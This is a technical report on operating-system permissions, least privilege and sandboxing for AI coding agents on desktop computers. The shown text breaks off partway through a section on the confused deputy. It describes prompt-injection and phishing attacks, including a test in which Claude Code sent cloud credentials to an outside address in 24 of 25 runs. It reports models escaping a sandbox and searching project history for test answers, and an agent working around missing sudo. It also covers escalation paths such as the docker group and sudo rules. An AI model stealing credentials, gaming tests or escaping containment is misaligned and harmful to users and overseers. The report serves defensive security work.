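# Least privilege and sandboxing for software agents on desktop operating systems

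## How an operating system decides what a program may do

Least privilege is the security principle that a program should hold only the rights its task needs. Sandboxing is one way to apply it, in which the operating system confines a program to a limited environment and blocks everything outside, including things the program's user could do. Both ideas are decades older than present-day AI, but software agents have made them more important. An agent is a program that runs actions chosen by an AI model, such as commands, file edits or clicks, on somebody's computer. On a desktop machine, the agent normally starts with all the rights of the person who launched it. The extent of those rights depends on how Windows, macOS and Linux decide what any program may do.

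A process is a running program. It can compute in its own memory, but it must send a request to the kernel to open a file, use the network or access another process. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the hardware. Before it opens a file for a process, it performs a permission check, comparing the process's identity with the file's access rules. That identity is usually a user account, which the system keeps for each person who logs in and for some background services. Security writers call the identity that holds the rights a principal. The kernel does not check what the program is for, who wrote it or why it is requesting the file.

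### The check on Windows and on Unix

When a user logs in to a Windows computer, Windows creates a record called an access token. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, it contains a security identifier for the user's account, identifiers for the groups the user belongs to, and a list of the user's privileges. A privilege in this sense is a right over the whole system, such as the right to load a driver. Every process that runs on the user's behalf gets a copy of the token.

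Windows compares the token with the file's access control list, or ACL. Each entry in the list allows or denies particular rights to one user, group or login session. According to Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*, Windows reads the entries in order and refuses access as soon as one of them denies a requested right to an identifier in the token. It grants access once the entries have allowed every requested right. If it reaches the end and some right is still missing, it refuses access. An object with no ACL is open to everyone.

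The order of entries in an access control list can decide whether a request succeeds. Suppose the first entry denies Ben write access, and the second grants read and write access to a group called Family, which includes Ben and Alice. Ben's request to write fails at the first entry. Alice's succeeds because the first entry doesn't apply to her and the second grants her write access. If the entries were swapped, Ben could write too.

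Unix-style systems, among them Linux and macOS, have a more compact scheme. Each process carries a numeric user ID and one or more group IDs. Each file has an owner, a group and nine mode bits, which say whether the owner, the members of the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. If the process has the owner's ID, only the owner's three bits count; failing that, the kernel looks at the group's bits, and failing that, at everyone else's. A file that holds a private key typically lets its owner read and write and lets nobody else do anything. The administrator account, root, has user ID 0 and passes nearly every such check. (Both systems also support longer ACLs.)

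A Unix process has several user IDs. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* distinguishes the real ID, which determines who owns the process, from the effective ID, which the kernel checks when the process uses shared resources. The two are normally equal, but they can differ because some programs, such as the one that changes a password, have a setuid bit that makes them run with the rights of the program file's owner, whoever starts them.

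With that exception, a process inherits its identity from its parent. A new Linux process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs, as the Arch Linux manual explains, and it keeps its real ID when it loads a different program. On Windows, a new process runs in the security context of the process that created it, according to Microsoft's *CreateProcessA function*. So if Alice opens a terminal that starts a package installer, and the installer runs a stranger's script, the script runs under Alice's user ID.

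### Least privilege and ambient authority

In the classic statement of least privilege, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it makes misuse easier to investigate, since fewer programs could have been responsible.

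Least privilege was one of eight design principles, and desktop systems follow some of the others quite well. One is to deny access by default, and on Windows, Alice gets no access if the access control list has no entry for her account or groups. Another is to check every access. Desktop systems follow least privilege much less well, because the principal they check is Alice, and her rights go far beyond what any one of her programs needs.

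Designers made that choice for a practical reason. An ACL has to name the principals it covers, and somebody has to keep those names up to date. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that this is hard when principals come and go all the time, as processes do. Designers therefore settled on the user account, which is coarse but stable, and which an administrator can list and reason about. As a result, the check cannot distinguish a card game from a password manager running under the same account.

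Miller and colleagues also defined ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. To open a file on Unix, a program gives the kernel the file's name but no credential, and the kernel opens the file if the program's account has the right. In this report, ambient authority means the rights a program can use merely because of the account it runs under, without anyone having handed them over for the task.

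Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (also from 2003), illustrate the alternative by comparing two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two names to `cp`, which must open the files itself. Since Alice might type any name, `cp` needs access to every file she could name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two open connections, known as file descriptors. `cat` can then make the same copy without any other access to her files, although in practice it also runs with all of Alice's permissions.

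The same paper separates permission from authority. Permissions are the rights a program holds directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. If one program may read a file and will send the text to a second program on request, the second has authority to read the file although the permission check would refuse it. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions of the two notions. The gap between them can be large, and Miller and Shapiro note that it is unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder meant to minimise. For agents the wider notion is the one to watch, since an agent's usefulness lies largely in operating other programs. (A program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own rights is known as a confused deputy.)

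### What an agent adds

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing as AI models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. The model only produces output. Ordinary software, called the harness, passes information to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. When the model outputs a request for a shell command, the harness starts the command as a child process and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next action. The model may well run in a distant data centre, but this doesn't affect the permission check, because the harness and its children are processes on Alice's computer, under her account.

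Agents also make least privilege harder to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the rights it will need, but an agent receives its tasks as sentences from the user. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for software projects. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and touch nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. Nobody could have written either policy before the user typed the request. By the second request, the agent has also read text from a page that strangers can edit.

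*How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts the risks of agents by source. The user may direct the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness, for instance by having it run a destructive command that the user does not understand. The model may also do something harmful that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions.

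The remaining source is an outside attacker. Some attackers use conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent. Others use prompt injection, placing text in a web page, an email, a software project's README file or anything else the agent reads, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection is hard to block because agents are supposed to follow some of the instructions they read. A tool's documentation, for example, has to influence how the agent uses the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a useful adjustment differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

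### Alice starts a coding agent

Alice has an ordinary account, without administrator rights, on a computer she shares with Ben. She opens a terminal in a project folder, starts a coding agent and tells it to fix a failing test. Neither she nor the harness has set up any further restrictions. The agent starts work in the project folder, but the operating system does not confine it there.

| Action by the agent | What the check finds | Result |
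|---|---|---|
| Edit the project | Alice owns the files | Allowed |
| Read her private keys and cloud credentials | Alice owns the files | Allowed |
| Read her browser profile | Alice owns the files | Allowed |
| Read, overwrite or delete her documents and photographs | Alice owns the files | Allowed |
| Send data to an outside server | Ordinary accounts may open outgoing connections | Allowed |
| Install a driver | Only an administrator may do this | Refused |
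| Replace part of the operating system | Only an administrator or the system itself may do this | Refused |
| Read Ben's private files | Ben's files give Alice no rights | Refused |

Real machines are stricter than some of these rows suggest. macOS requests consent before a program first opens certain folders, browsers encrypt some of what they store, and an employer's firewall may block some destinations. A kernel flaw, however, can let through a request that should be refused. The pattern still holds on all three desktop systems, and the effects extend beyond the disk. With Alice's keys the agent can change code on a remote server, and with her cloud credentials it can delete machines she rents. It can also influence what her other programs do later by editing the settings files they load at startup.

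In February 2026, during an internal security test at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to launch Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read the file that holds credentials for Amazon's cloud service and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. None of the steps required administrator rights. The employee was entitled to read the file, so a permission check based on the account gave no protection.

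The actions in the table that need elevated privileges, meaning rights to change the whole machine, affect the operating system and the computer's other users. Almost everything that Alice would be upset to lose is in the rows marked "Allowed", where ambient authority leaves it exposed. The administrator prompt does not protect her photographs, but it is still useful for blocking drivers. A driver runs inside the kernel, where it can switch off every other protection, so any attempt to confine the agent depends on keeping the agent out of the kernel.

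Separate accounts can limit the damage an agent does on a shared computer. If Alice's agent goes wrong, Ben's tax records and their daughter's schoolwork are unaffected, provided that each person has an account and the home folders are private. (For years, some Linux distributions created home folders that every account could read.) Accounts were designed to provide this protection on machines that many people used at once. It is lost if the family shares one login, and it is absent on most laptops because only one person uses them. The software engineer Alpert (2025) observes in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that accounts do form a security boundary, but in practice people do all their work in a single one. She finds no good way to let an agent use everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank and a few keys.

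As a remedy, Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that a person responsible for valuable information might want a second principal, without access to that information, for unrelated work. The operating system would enforce the separation with its existing checks. Few people adopted this habit because it means logging in and out, or moving files back and forth, to guard against their own programs.

### Sandboxes, prompts and instructions

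A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system, or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), refuses a program actions that its user could otherwise take. Alice's agent might run in a sandbox that gives it access only to the project folder and one server for downloading software libraries. It could not read her private key, even though she owns the file, because each request must pass the sandbox's rules as well as the ordinary permission check. The rules also apply to child processes, since the agent could otherwise escape by starting one. The sandbox refuses a forbidden action regardless of what led the agent to attempt it. Anthropic gives the example of credentials, which cannot be stolen from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker.

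People often use the word "sandbox" loosely for two other safeguards. One is the permission prompt, which the harness shows the user before an action runs. It relies on Alice to understand the action and to be paying attention. Once she approves, the action and anything it starts run with all her rights. If she approves a command that runs the project's tests, and one of the test files contains code that reads her keys, the keys are exposed even though the prompt worked as intended.

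Training and instructions such as "never read files outside this folder" change what a model is likely to do. Christodorescu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee conditional and statistical, and contrast it with the deterministic rules that an operating system enforces. They imagine a guard that refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

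Actual models can do much better than that imaginary guard. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since superseded, succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after a hundred adaptive attempts. These rates are respectable for a filter but too high for a security boundary, because an attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of agents. They also don't cover the phishing exercise, where the instructions came from the user and the model had no obvious reason to distrust them. A sandbox without the credentials file, or without a route to the attacker's server, would have stopped that theft in all 25 runs.

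A sandbox's rules cover files, processes and network addresses, but not what the user wants. If the agent is allowed to write to Alice's project folder, the sandbox won't stop it from deleting a week of her work there, whether or not she wanted that. The instruction and the prompt are still needed for such cases.

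## Why desktop programs ask for elevated privileges

An agent running under a user's account has only that account's rights, so it cannot install a driver if the user cannot. Many ordinary programs need more rights than this and must request them. Windows dims the screen and shows a prompt, macOS requests an administrator's password, and on Linux the user types `sudo` before a command. Some of these programs cannot do their work without elevated privileges, and will need them until the operating system offers a safer way to do the task. Others need them only because a developer saved a settings file in a protected folder, which a few changed lines of code can fix.

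### Tasks that need the rights

A task needs elevated privileges when its effects reach beyond the account of the person who starts it. For example, a driver runs inside the kernel, a firewall rule affects every user's connections, and a service is a background program that the system starts by itself, often under a more powerful account than the user's. A program installed for all users sits in a shared folder. If Alice could change that folder without elevated privileges, so could anything running under her account, and the changed code would run with Ben's rights when he next opened the program. Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* lists other such tasks, including creating user accounts, configuring automatic updates and opening another user's folder.

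The number of tasks that need elevated privileges depends on how finely the operating system divides its rights. Windows XP had a single right for changing the clock and the time zone. The clock matters for security because login protocols such as Kerberos rely on it, but the time zone only affects how the time is displayed. The Microsoft engineer Russinovich reports in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* that some companies had to leave travelling employees as administrators just so they could correct the time zone on their laptops, while their other employees had ordinary accounts. Windows Vista introduced a separate right for the time zone and gave it to all users.

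Apple has made similar changes. In *BSD Privilege Escalation on macOS*, a guide for developers, the engineer Quinn recalls that Mac programs have been able to ping other computers without root since 2002. Since macOS 10.14, they have also been able to listen on low-numbered network ports, which Unix traditionally reserved for root. Packet capture tools still need root because they have to open a protected device.

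### Needs that arise by accident

On Windows, programs for all users are normally installed in the Program Files folder, which ordinary accounts can read but not change. Windows also stores settings in a database called the registry, which has one part for the whole machine and another for each user. Only administrators can change most of the machine-wide part. A game that saves scores in its own program folder, or its screen size in the machine-wide registry, therefore needs administrator rights. According to Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009), storing settings and data in these protected locations is the most common unnecessary use of administrator rights.

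Other programs request more access than they use. For instance, a program that only needs to read a protected file will fail in an ordinary account if it also requests write access. Still others check the user's access token for the Administrators group at startup and quit if they don't find it.

*A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities* (Chen, Dunagan and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool that finds why a program fails without administrator privileges, and does so without the program's source code. By then Microsoft had published a list of 188 programs that did not work properly in a limited account. Running such a program in an ordinary account and collecting the refused requests was not enough to find the cause, because Windows refuses many requests without anybody noticing, even when the user is an administrator.

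They ran each program as an administrator instead, on a modified Windows XP kernel. Whenever a permission check succeeded and the token contained the Administrators group, the kernel temporarily removed the group and repeated the check. If the second check failed, the kernel logged the program, the object and the right requested. The program continued with the result of the first check. Repeating a check is safe because it changes nothing, whereas repeating a request to open a file would have meant closing the file and opening it again.

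Some programs complicate this by requesting every right the user is entitled to. An administrator is entitled to more rights than an ordinary user, so repeating the check without administrator rights gives a different answer even if the program never uses the extra rights. The tax program TurboTax made 303 such requests when it started, and 189 of the answers depended on administrator rights. For these requests, the researchers logged an entry only if the program later used a right that an ordinary user would have lacked.

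As a trial, they recorded one of their own computers during office hours for three periods of two hours.

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All security checks | 1,756,000 | 1,124,000 | 913,000 |
| Checks with a user's token | 417,257 | 315,014 | 422,783 |
| Failures with administrator rights | 79,317 | 64,336 | 94,453 |
| Failures without administrator rights | 81,597 | 66,385 | 97,170 |
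| Difference | 2,280 | 2,049 | 2,717 |

Administrator rights changed the outcome of 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the checks made with a user's token. Even that overstates the need for them, because some programs request more access, are refused, and still work with less. Two thousand entries are too many to read, but the researchers needed less than 20 seconds of tracing to diagnose a single program, which left only a handful of entries.

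To test a diagnosis, the researchers reversed the procedure by running the program in an ordinary account and making the logged checks succeed. If the program worked, the log had captured every reason it needed elevated privileges in the parts they had used. They could also find out which checks mattered by making only some of them succeed. They tested eight programs this way.

| Program | Logged checks | Cause | Possible fix |
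|---|---|---|---|
| Bob the Builder, a children's game | 15 of 4,002 | Settings in the machine-wide registry | Save them per user |
| Razzle, a Microsoft build tool | 7 of 8,660 | A helper program removes users from the source folder's access control list | Stop removing them |
| Microsoft Greetings 2001 | 37 of 12,618 | Machine-wide settings, access to a program file and an administrator check | Save settings per user |
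| Remote Access Service | 7 of 2,566 | A library function lists all users' network connections | Use a service, or list only one user's connections |
| Windows power options | 5 of 1,364 | Access to a machine-wide registry key | Create a group that may change them |
| Windows clock and calendar | 3 of 455 | The right to set the clock | Offer a read-only view |
| Diablo II, a game | 3 of 1,573 | Access to the CD drive, probably more than the game needs | Request less access |
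| TurboTax 2003 | 11 of 12,503 | An administrator check at start-up | Remove the check |

Requiring administrator rights was arguably justified only for the Remote Access Service and the power options. The Remote Access Service connected employees to their company's network and switched all of the computer's connections to the new link, including those of other users. The power options were stored separately for each user, but if one user turned off the hard disk, it could interrupt a program that another user had left running.

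The clock needed administrator rights because its designers had not expected anyone to open it just to see the calendar. In TurboTax, the start-up check was the only obstacle. After bypassing it, the researchers filled in and printed a tax form from an ordinary account. A transcript of a customer-service conversation suggested that the check was a quick answer to privacy complaints, since an administrator could read other people's tax data anyway. The developers of TurboTax, Diablo II and Bob the Builder had not replied, so the researchers could only guess at their reasons.

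The researchers chose programs that they knew would fail, so the study does not show how common accidental needs were. The tests could also have missed checks in features that nobody opened. But the repairs were often easy. The successor to Microsoft Greetings worked without administrator rights, and the developers of Razzle had already planned their fix.

### Why developers didn't notice

Bugs like these normally get fixed when enough people run into them, but few people did. Windows setup steered users towards an administrator account, where a program that saved its settings in Program Files worked. Fathi's *User Account Control* (2008) reports that, excluding companies and families that used parental controls, 75 percent of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. The people who ran into the failures were children and office workers with standard accounts.

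Those users often could not tell what was wrong. In an ordinary account, Diablo II displayed a message about an empty CD drive even when the disc was in it. Chen and colleagues describe the result as social pressure: finding the cause took time, and starting each faulty program from a separate administrator account was a nuisance, so people used an administrator account for everything. As a result, developers received even fewer complaints.

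User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2006–07, was meant to break this circle. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two access tokens, one with full rights and one with only a few harmless privileges, such as shutting down the computer. In the limited token, Windows marks the Administrators group as "deny only". According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, the desktop program Explorer runs with the limited token, and programs that the administrator starts from Explorer inherit it.

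The deny-only mark keeps the Administrators group in Ben's limited token, where it counts for entries that deny access but not for those that grant it. Removing the group entirely could give him access to files he couldn't otherwise open. Suppose a file's access control list denies access to Administrators and then grants it to Family, another group Ben belongs to. Without Administrators in his token, the denial would no longer apply to him, and he could open the file through Family.

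A program that needs elevated privileges usually declares this in its manifest, a short description inside the program file. Windows also identifies certain older programs as likely installers, for instance because "setup" or "install" appears in the file name. Before starting such a program, Windows displays a prompt over a dimmed screenshot on a secure desktop. This desktop is separate and belongs to the system, so other programs can't alter the prompt or click on it. An administrator only has to approve the prompt, while a standard user needs an administrator's password. Windows then starts a new process with a full administrator token, while the programs already running keep their limited ones.

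Microsoft aimed User Account Control at developers as much as at users. Russinovich argues that if people had needed to switch accounts for every administrative task, most would have switched to the administrator account once and stayed there. User Account Control instead starts even an administrator's programs with ordinary rights, so a developer whose program saves settings where only administrators can write sees the failure on their own machine.

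According to Fathi, 775,312 different programs caused elevation prompts in the first several months after Vista's release. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that did so had fallen 78 percent, to 168,149. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50 to 33 percent, where a session lasts from sign-in to sign-out, or 24 hours at most.

Fathi credits the drop in prompts to developers who had updated their software, but also expects prompts to become rarer as a computer ages, because people install most of their programs when it is new. The figures came from users who had agreed to send Microsoft data. They also count an installer separately from the program it installs, so they don't show how many programs needed administrator rights in daily use.

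Windows itself caused about 40 percent of the prompts. Its components made up 17 of the 50 most frequent sources in the original Vista and 29 in the first service pack, partly because outside developers had reduced the prompts from their programs. In Windows 7, Microsoft allowed ordinary users to do more. It also stopped prompting administrators by default when they changed Windows settings, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* (2009).

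Users approved most prompts, often out of habit, and many wanted a list of trusted programs that could skip them. Microsoft refused. Russinovich points out that an installer, which runs once with administrator rights, could use them to add its own program to the list. Developers would then have had no reason to fix their code.

### Keeping old programs working

Microsoft could not wait for every developer to publish a new version, so Vista also included a feature Microsoft called file and registry virtualization. Suppose an old program running under Alice's account tries to create `C:\Windows\Application.ini`. The account lacks permission to write there, so Windows creates the file in a private folder in Alice's profile and reports success to the program. When the program later reads the file, Windows checks the private folder before the shared one. It treats the machine-wide registry in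 much the same way.

Windows also has compatibility fixes, which Microsoft calls shims, for particular programs. One makes a program's check for administrator rights succeed even when the user isn't an administrator. Another makes a program's attempt to delete a shared file appear to succeed, although the file remains.

Virtualization gives each user a separate copy of a redirected file, so when one user changes a setting in an old program, other users won't see the change. Russinovich demonstrated the redirection with a command prompt. With virtualization on, the prompt appeared to create a file in the Windows folder. When he turned virtualization off, the prompt could no longer find the file.

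Windows never redirects changes to program files. If it did, a program that updated itself in one user's account would leave that user with a private version that an administrator's updater could not detect. The update fails instead, which is one reason developers install update services with elevated privileges.

Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* still describes virtualization as a short-term fix. It applies only to 32-bit programs that run without elevation and do not request a particular level of rights in their manifest. Windows simply denies newer programs access. This limit probably affected developers' incentives, since anyone writing a new program would still encounter the failure.

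### How macOS and Linux handle the same needs

Mac developers face the same choices with different tools. Quinn separates one-shot rights, which a program uses for a single authorized operation, from ongoing rights, which it gets by installing a daemon (a background service) that always runs as root. Developers often request one-shot rights for an installer when they need ongoing ones, because the installer includes an updater that will have to replace files later.

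Quinn lists at least seven ways to run code as root on macOS. He recommends an installer package for developers who need root only during installation, since macOS can install the package with the user's authorization. An app that needs ongoing privileges can include a small privileged helper tool. The main program runs under the user's account and sends requests to the helper. The helper is a broker, a more trusted program that checks a less trusted program's request before performing a restricted action for it.

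According to the notes to an Apple sample program, putting privileged code in a separate helper process means that users can still install the app by dragging it into a folder and that the whole app doesn't have to run as root. Quinn advises developers never to run a graphical interface as root because it relies on so much code. In a forum answer, *Creating a privileged helper to support automatic updates*, he adds that companies tend to prefer installer packages and often don't want automatic updates, since they control versions with their own management tools. Since macOS 13, users have been able to switch off an app's background helpers in System Settings, according to Apple's *Updating helper executables from earlier versions of macOS*.

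A broker has to decide whether to carry out each request. It can check that the user has permission, or that the request comes from the right app. Quinn warns that if the app loads a plug-in into its own process, a broker that checks the app can't distinguish the plug-in's requests from the app's.

Linux users get much of their software from a package manager, which downloads packages from the distribution's collection and installs them for all users of the computer. The files go into folders owned by root, so installation normally needs root's rights. On the command line, `sudo` provides them. Because `sudo` is a setuid program, it always starts with root's rights and must itself check whether the user may run the command. In *SUID-less NixOS / NoNewPrivileges*, the blogger Grimmauld considers setuid reasonable for `sudo`, since the program's whole purpose is to raise a user's rights, but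 notes that this can also be done without setuid.

Many other setuid programs run with far more rights than their tasks require. *Practical Techniques to Obviate Setuid-to-Root Binaries* (Jain et al., 2014) studied the 28 most widely installed on Debian and Ubuntu. One was `mount`, which attaches the files on a disk or USB stick to the computer's tree of folders. The kernel reserves this operation for root because a malicious user could otherwise cover the folder of system settings with a false one. But administrators want ordinary users to be able to open USB sticks, so distributions give `mount` all of root's rights and rely on it to refuse everything except the devices and folders that the administrator has approved. An attacker who finds a bug in `mount` may be able to change passwords or replace system files.

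Jain and colleagues traced most such needs to eight system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The kernel's rules for these calls were too coarse, much like the Windows XP rule for the time zone. In the researchers' prototype, the kernel itself checked whether an ordinary user was allowed to mount a particular device in a particular place. They changed 715 lines of kernel code, and none of the 40 past exploits they considered would have given an attacker root's rights through the setuid programs. The changes reduced performance by at most 7.4 percent in their tests. Linux already divided root's power into about 36 smaller rights, but more than 38 percent of the kernel's checks for them required the same very broad right.

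Linux desktops also use brokers. With polkit, a program in Alice's account requests a specific action, such as formatting a disk, from a privileged service. The service checks with polkit before proceeding, and polkit may first require an administrator's password. Each action has its own rule. Some rules keep an approval for a short time, typically five minutes. During that time, the same program can repeat the action without another password, even if the details of the request differ. PackageKit, a service for installing software, allows such repeats for signed packages when the user is at the computer, but requires a password every time for an untrusted local file.

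Until recently, polkit's password helper was a setuid program. Boccassi (2024), in *systemd-socket-activation.patch*, proposed running it as a system service because an attacker who starts a setuid program controls the conditions in which it runs. The system sets the conditions in which a service starts, and an outsider can only send it messages. openSUSE adopted a version of polkit with this option in January 2026, according to its change log.

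### Installing for one user

If only Alice will use a program, its installer can put the files in her own folder and the settings in her part of the registry. She already has permission to change both, so neither installation nor updates need an administrator. This avoids many elevation requests without changing the operating system.

Developers use Docker Desktop to run software in isolated packages called containers, and on Windows they can install it for all users or for one user. According to Docker's *Understand permission requirements for Windows*, an installation for all users puts the program in Program Files and adds a helper service that runs as SYSTEM, one of the most powerful accounts in Windows. An installation for one user requires no administrator rights and leaves out the service. It also lacks support for Windows containers and one kind of virtual machine, though Docker expects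 the remaining options to cover most needs. Docker lists its smaller attack surface, meaning less code for an attacker to target, as an advantage.

A program installed in Alice's own folder has less protection against unwanted changes (integrity) than one in Program Files. Ordinary accounts cannot modify programs in Program Files, but anything that runs under Alice's account, including her agent, can replace a program in her folder. The agent could already influence her other programs through their settings files, so this may add little risk for a calculator or a music player. It adds more for a password manager, since an altered copy could read every password that Alice unlocks.

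The danger is greater if Alice or Ben later runs such a program with administrator rights. Russinovich explains that malware with ordinary rights could replace one of the program's libraries beforehand, and the library would then run with administrator rights too. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) therefore recommends that an installer for one user run without elevation, and that an installer that needs elevation put the program in Program Files rather than the user's folder.

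### What still needs elevation

On all three systems, installing a program for all users is still a common reason for elevation, as is updating it later. Software that depends on deeper parts of the operating system also still needs elevation. Even the single-user version of Docker Desktop on Windows needs an administrator to enable the Linux subsystem, if it isn't already enabled, and to change certain system settings. When Docker Desktop is installed for all users, its helper service manages virtual machines and edits the hosts file, which Windows uses to look up the addresses of named computers.

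Docker Desktop on the Mac now needs elevated privileges for fewer tasks. Up to version 4.88, it used a root helper to open low-numbered network ports. Since version 4.97, according to Docker, it has opened them itself without requiring authorization. Users may still need to enter a password to install its command-line tools in a shared system folder.

Development tools need elevated privileges for only some tasks. Microsoft recommends running Visual Studio, its programming environment, without elevation whenever possible. Installing it requires administrator rights, as do some kinds of building, debugging, performance measurement and deployment. A developer who often does these tasks may be tempted to run the whole program as an administrator all day.

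Some programs' need for elevated privileges becomes apparent only when the operating system changes. Windows Installer, which installs many Windows programs, can also repair them, sometimes in the background when a user first opens a program. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a security vulnerability by enforcing a requirement that an administrator approve such repairs. According to Microsoft's *Unexpected UAC prompts when running MSI repair operations* (2025), people with ordinary accounts then saw unexpected prompts, including in the design program AutoCAD. Office Professional Plus 2010 failed with an error while configuring itself for an ordinary user.

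Some installation packages already contained steps that run with elevated privileges, and Windows Installer had apparently been running them for ordinary users without a prompt. From late October 2025, Windows limited the prompts to repairs that run such a step, which solved the problem for AutoCAD. Companies can exempt other products, but Microsoft warns that an exemption removes the new protection for them.

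In 2025, Microsoft advised developers to request elevation only for the operation that needs it, and to consider moving that operation into a service. The advice accompanies Administrator protection, a Windows 11 feature that runs elevated programs under a separate hidden account. Macs and Linux desktops already separate privileged operations from the rest of a program in similar ways. Users see fewer prompts as a result, but the privileged code is still on the machine, often running in the background and waiting for requests from programs in the user's account.

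## How elevated software weakens the isolation of an agent

The privileged services on a desktop accept requests from programs in the user's account, including agents. Alice's agent has no permission to replace a system file. But if an updater running as root will replace the file on request, the agent has the authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, to replace it.

An agent's isolation is only as strong as the most privileged program that will act on its behalf or that it can alter. Desktops have many programs with elevated privileges, such as updaters and container tools, so an agent without those privileges may still cause effects that require them. Whether it can do this on a given machine depends on which requests those programs carry out and who can change the files they load.

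### Rights the user has already granted

An agent can gain administrator rights without any software flaw. Suppose Ben opens a Windows terminal as an administrator to install something, then starts a coding agent in the same window. The agent inherits the terminal's full access token, and so does every command it runs. Windows shows no further prompts, because it prompts before elevating a process, not each time an elevated process uses its rights.

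Ben has given up the boundary between ordinary programs and programs run as administrator, and with it most of the protection around the kernel. Microsoft does not treat the line between an administrator and the kernel as a security boundary in its servicing criteria for Windows, which set out the flaws it intends to patch. Ben can restore the boundary he gave up by starting the agent from an ordinary terminal and elevating only the commands that need it.

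After a user types their password, `sudo` on Linux and macOS normally lets them run further commands for a few minutes without retyping it. By default this applies only in the same terminal, so an agent can take advantage of it only by running commands there. Some people configure `sudo` to require no password, which lets an agent in their account become root at any time. Authensor (2026), a vendor of safety software for agents, considers passwordless `sudo` and approvals that last a long time common on developers' machines. This is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

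If `sudo` requires a password every time, an agent cannot use a remembered approval. Running the agent under an account with no `sudo` rights is a stronger protection. Linux can also start a process in a mode that prevents setuid programs, including `sudo`, from raising the rights of that process or its children.

Even a narrow `sudo` rule can weaken an agent's isolation. An OpenAI launch script ran the company's coding agent, Codex, in a container under an unprivileged account, behind a firewall that limited its network access. Setting up the firewall required root, so the developers let the agent's account run the firewall script through `sudo`. The agent could therefore run, as root, the program that set its own network limits. OpenAI's *fix: do not grant "node" user sudo access* (2025) removed the rule and made the launch script run the firewall script as root from outside the container.

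macOS has a broad grant of a different kind. A user can give an app Full Disk Access, which lifts the system's extra protection from data such as mail, messages and browser history. If the app is a terminal, macOS generally extends the grant to the command-line programs running inside it, because it holds the terminal responsible for their requests. Someone who granted this access a year ago to make a backup script work has also granted it to any agent they start there today.

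Full Disk Access removes the boundary macOS draws between applications in the same account, but it doesn't make the agent root, and ordinary file permissions still apply. The user can withdraw the access, or run the agent in a second terminal app that never had it. A developer can also package the agent as an app with its own identity, so that macOS handles its access separately.

### Membership of a powerful group

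On Linux, Docker's background service normally runs as root. Other programs send it requests through a socket, which is a local connection point. *Rootless Docker and Its Hidden Security Trade-Offs* (Muse, 2026) explains that the socket gives full access to anyone in the `docker` group. Developers join this group to use Docker without typing `sudo`, and many probably see it as a convenience. But the service can give a container access to any folder on the machine, so membership is roughly equivalent to being root.

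An agent in such an account may be able to change system files even if it cannot use `sudo`. In May 2026, a user reported in the online discussion *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC* that an agent had got around the lack of `sudo` rights.

Rootless Docker restores the boundary by running the service under the user's own account. A request to it can do no more than the user could, unless the kernel has a flaw. Kernel flaws matter here because rootless Docker depends on user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets a process act as root inside a limited environment while remaining an ordinary process outside it. The feature lets ordinary users reach kernel code that previously only root could reach, and Muse notes that kernel developers have concerns about this attack surface.

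Developers can lose the same boundary inside a development container, which many use to let a coding agent see the project but not the rest of the computer. If the project itself uses Docker, they may add a feature that runs Docker inside the container. Kaiser (2026), in *Podman, MicroVMs Or The Cloud*, points out that this feature requires the container to run in privileged mode, which lets a program inside it reach the host's whole disk. After what Kaiser describes as a one-line change, the limits on files, credentials and network access no longer hold.

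The alternatives Kaiser tested include Podman, a container tool that can run without a root service, and microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. On Macs, Docker already runs its containers inside a virtual machine, so root in a container isn't root on the Mac. The containers can still change any user folders that Docker shares with them.

### The confused deputy

A privileged helper is harder to judge than a group, because its developer intended it to do only a few things. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how such a program goes wrong. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output.

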